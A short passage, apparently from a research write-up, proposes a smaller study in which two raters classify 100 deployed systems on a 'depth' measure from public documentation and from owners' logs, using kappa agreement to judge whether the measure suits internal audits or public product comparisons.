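The experiment wouldn't show whether people can classify real systems consistently. In a smaller study, two people could independently classify 100 deployed systems, first from public documentation and then from the owners' logs. If their agreement on depth, measured by kappa, were high with the logs but low with the documentation, depth would suit a company's internal audits but not public comparisons between products.
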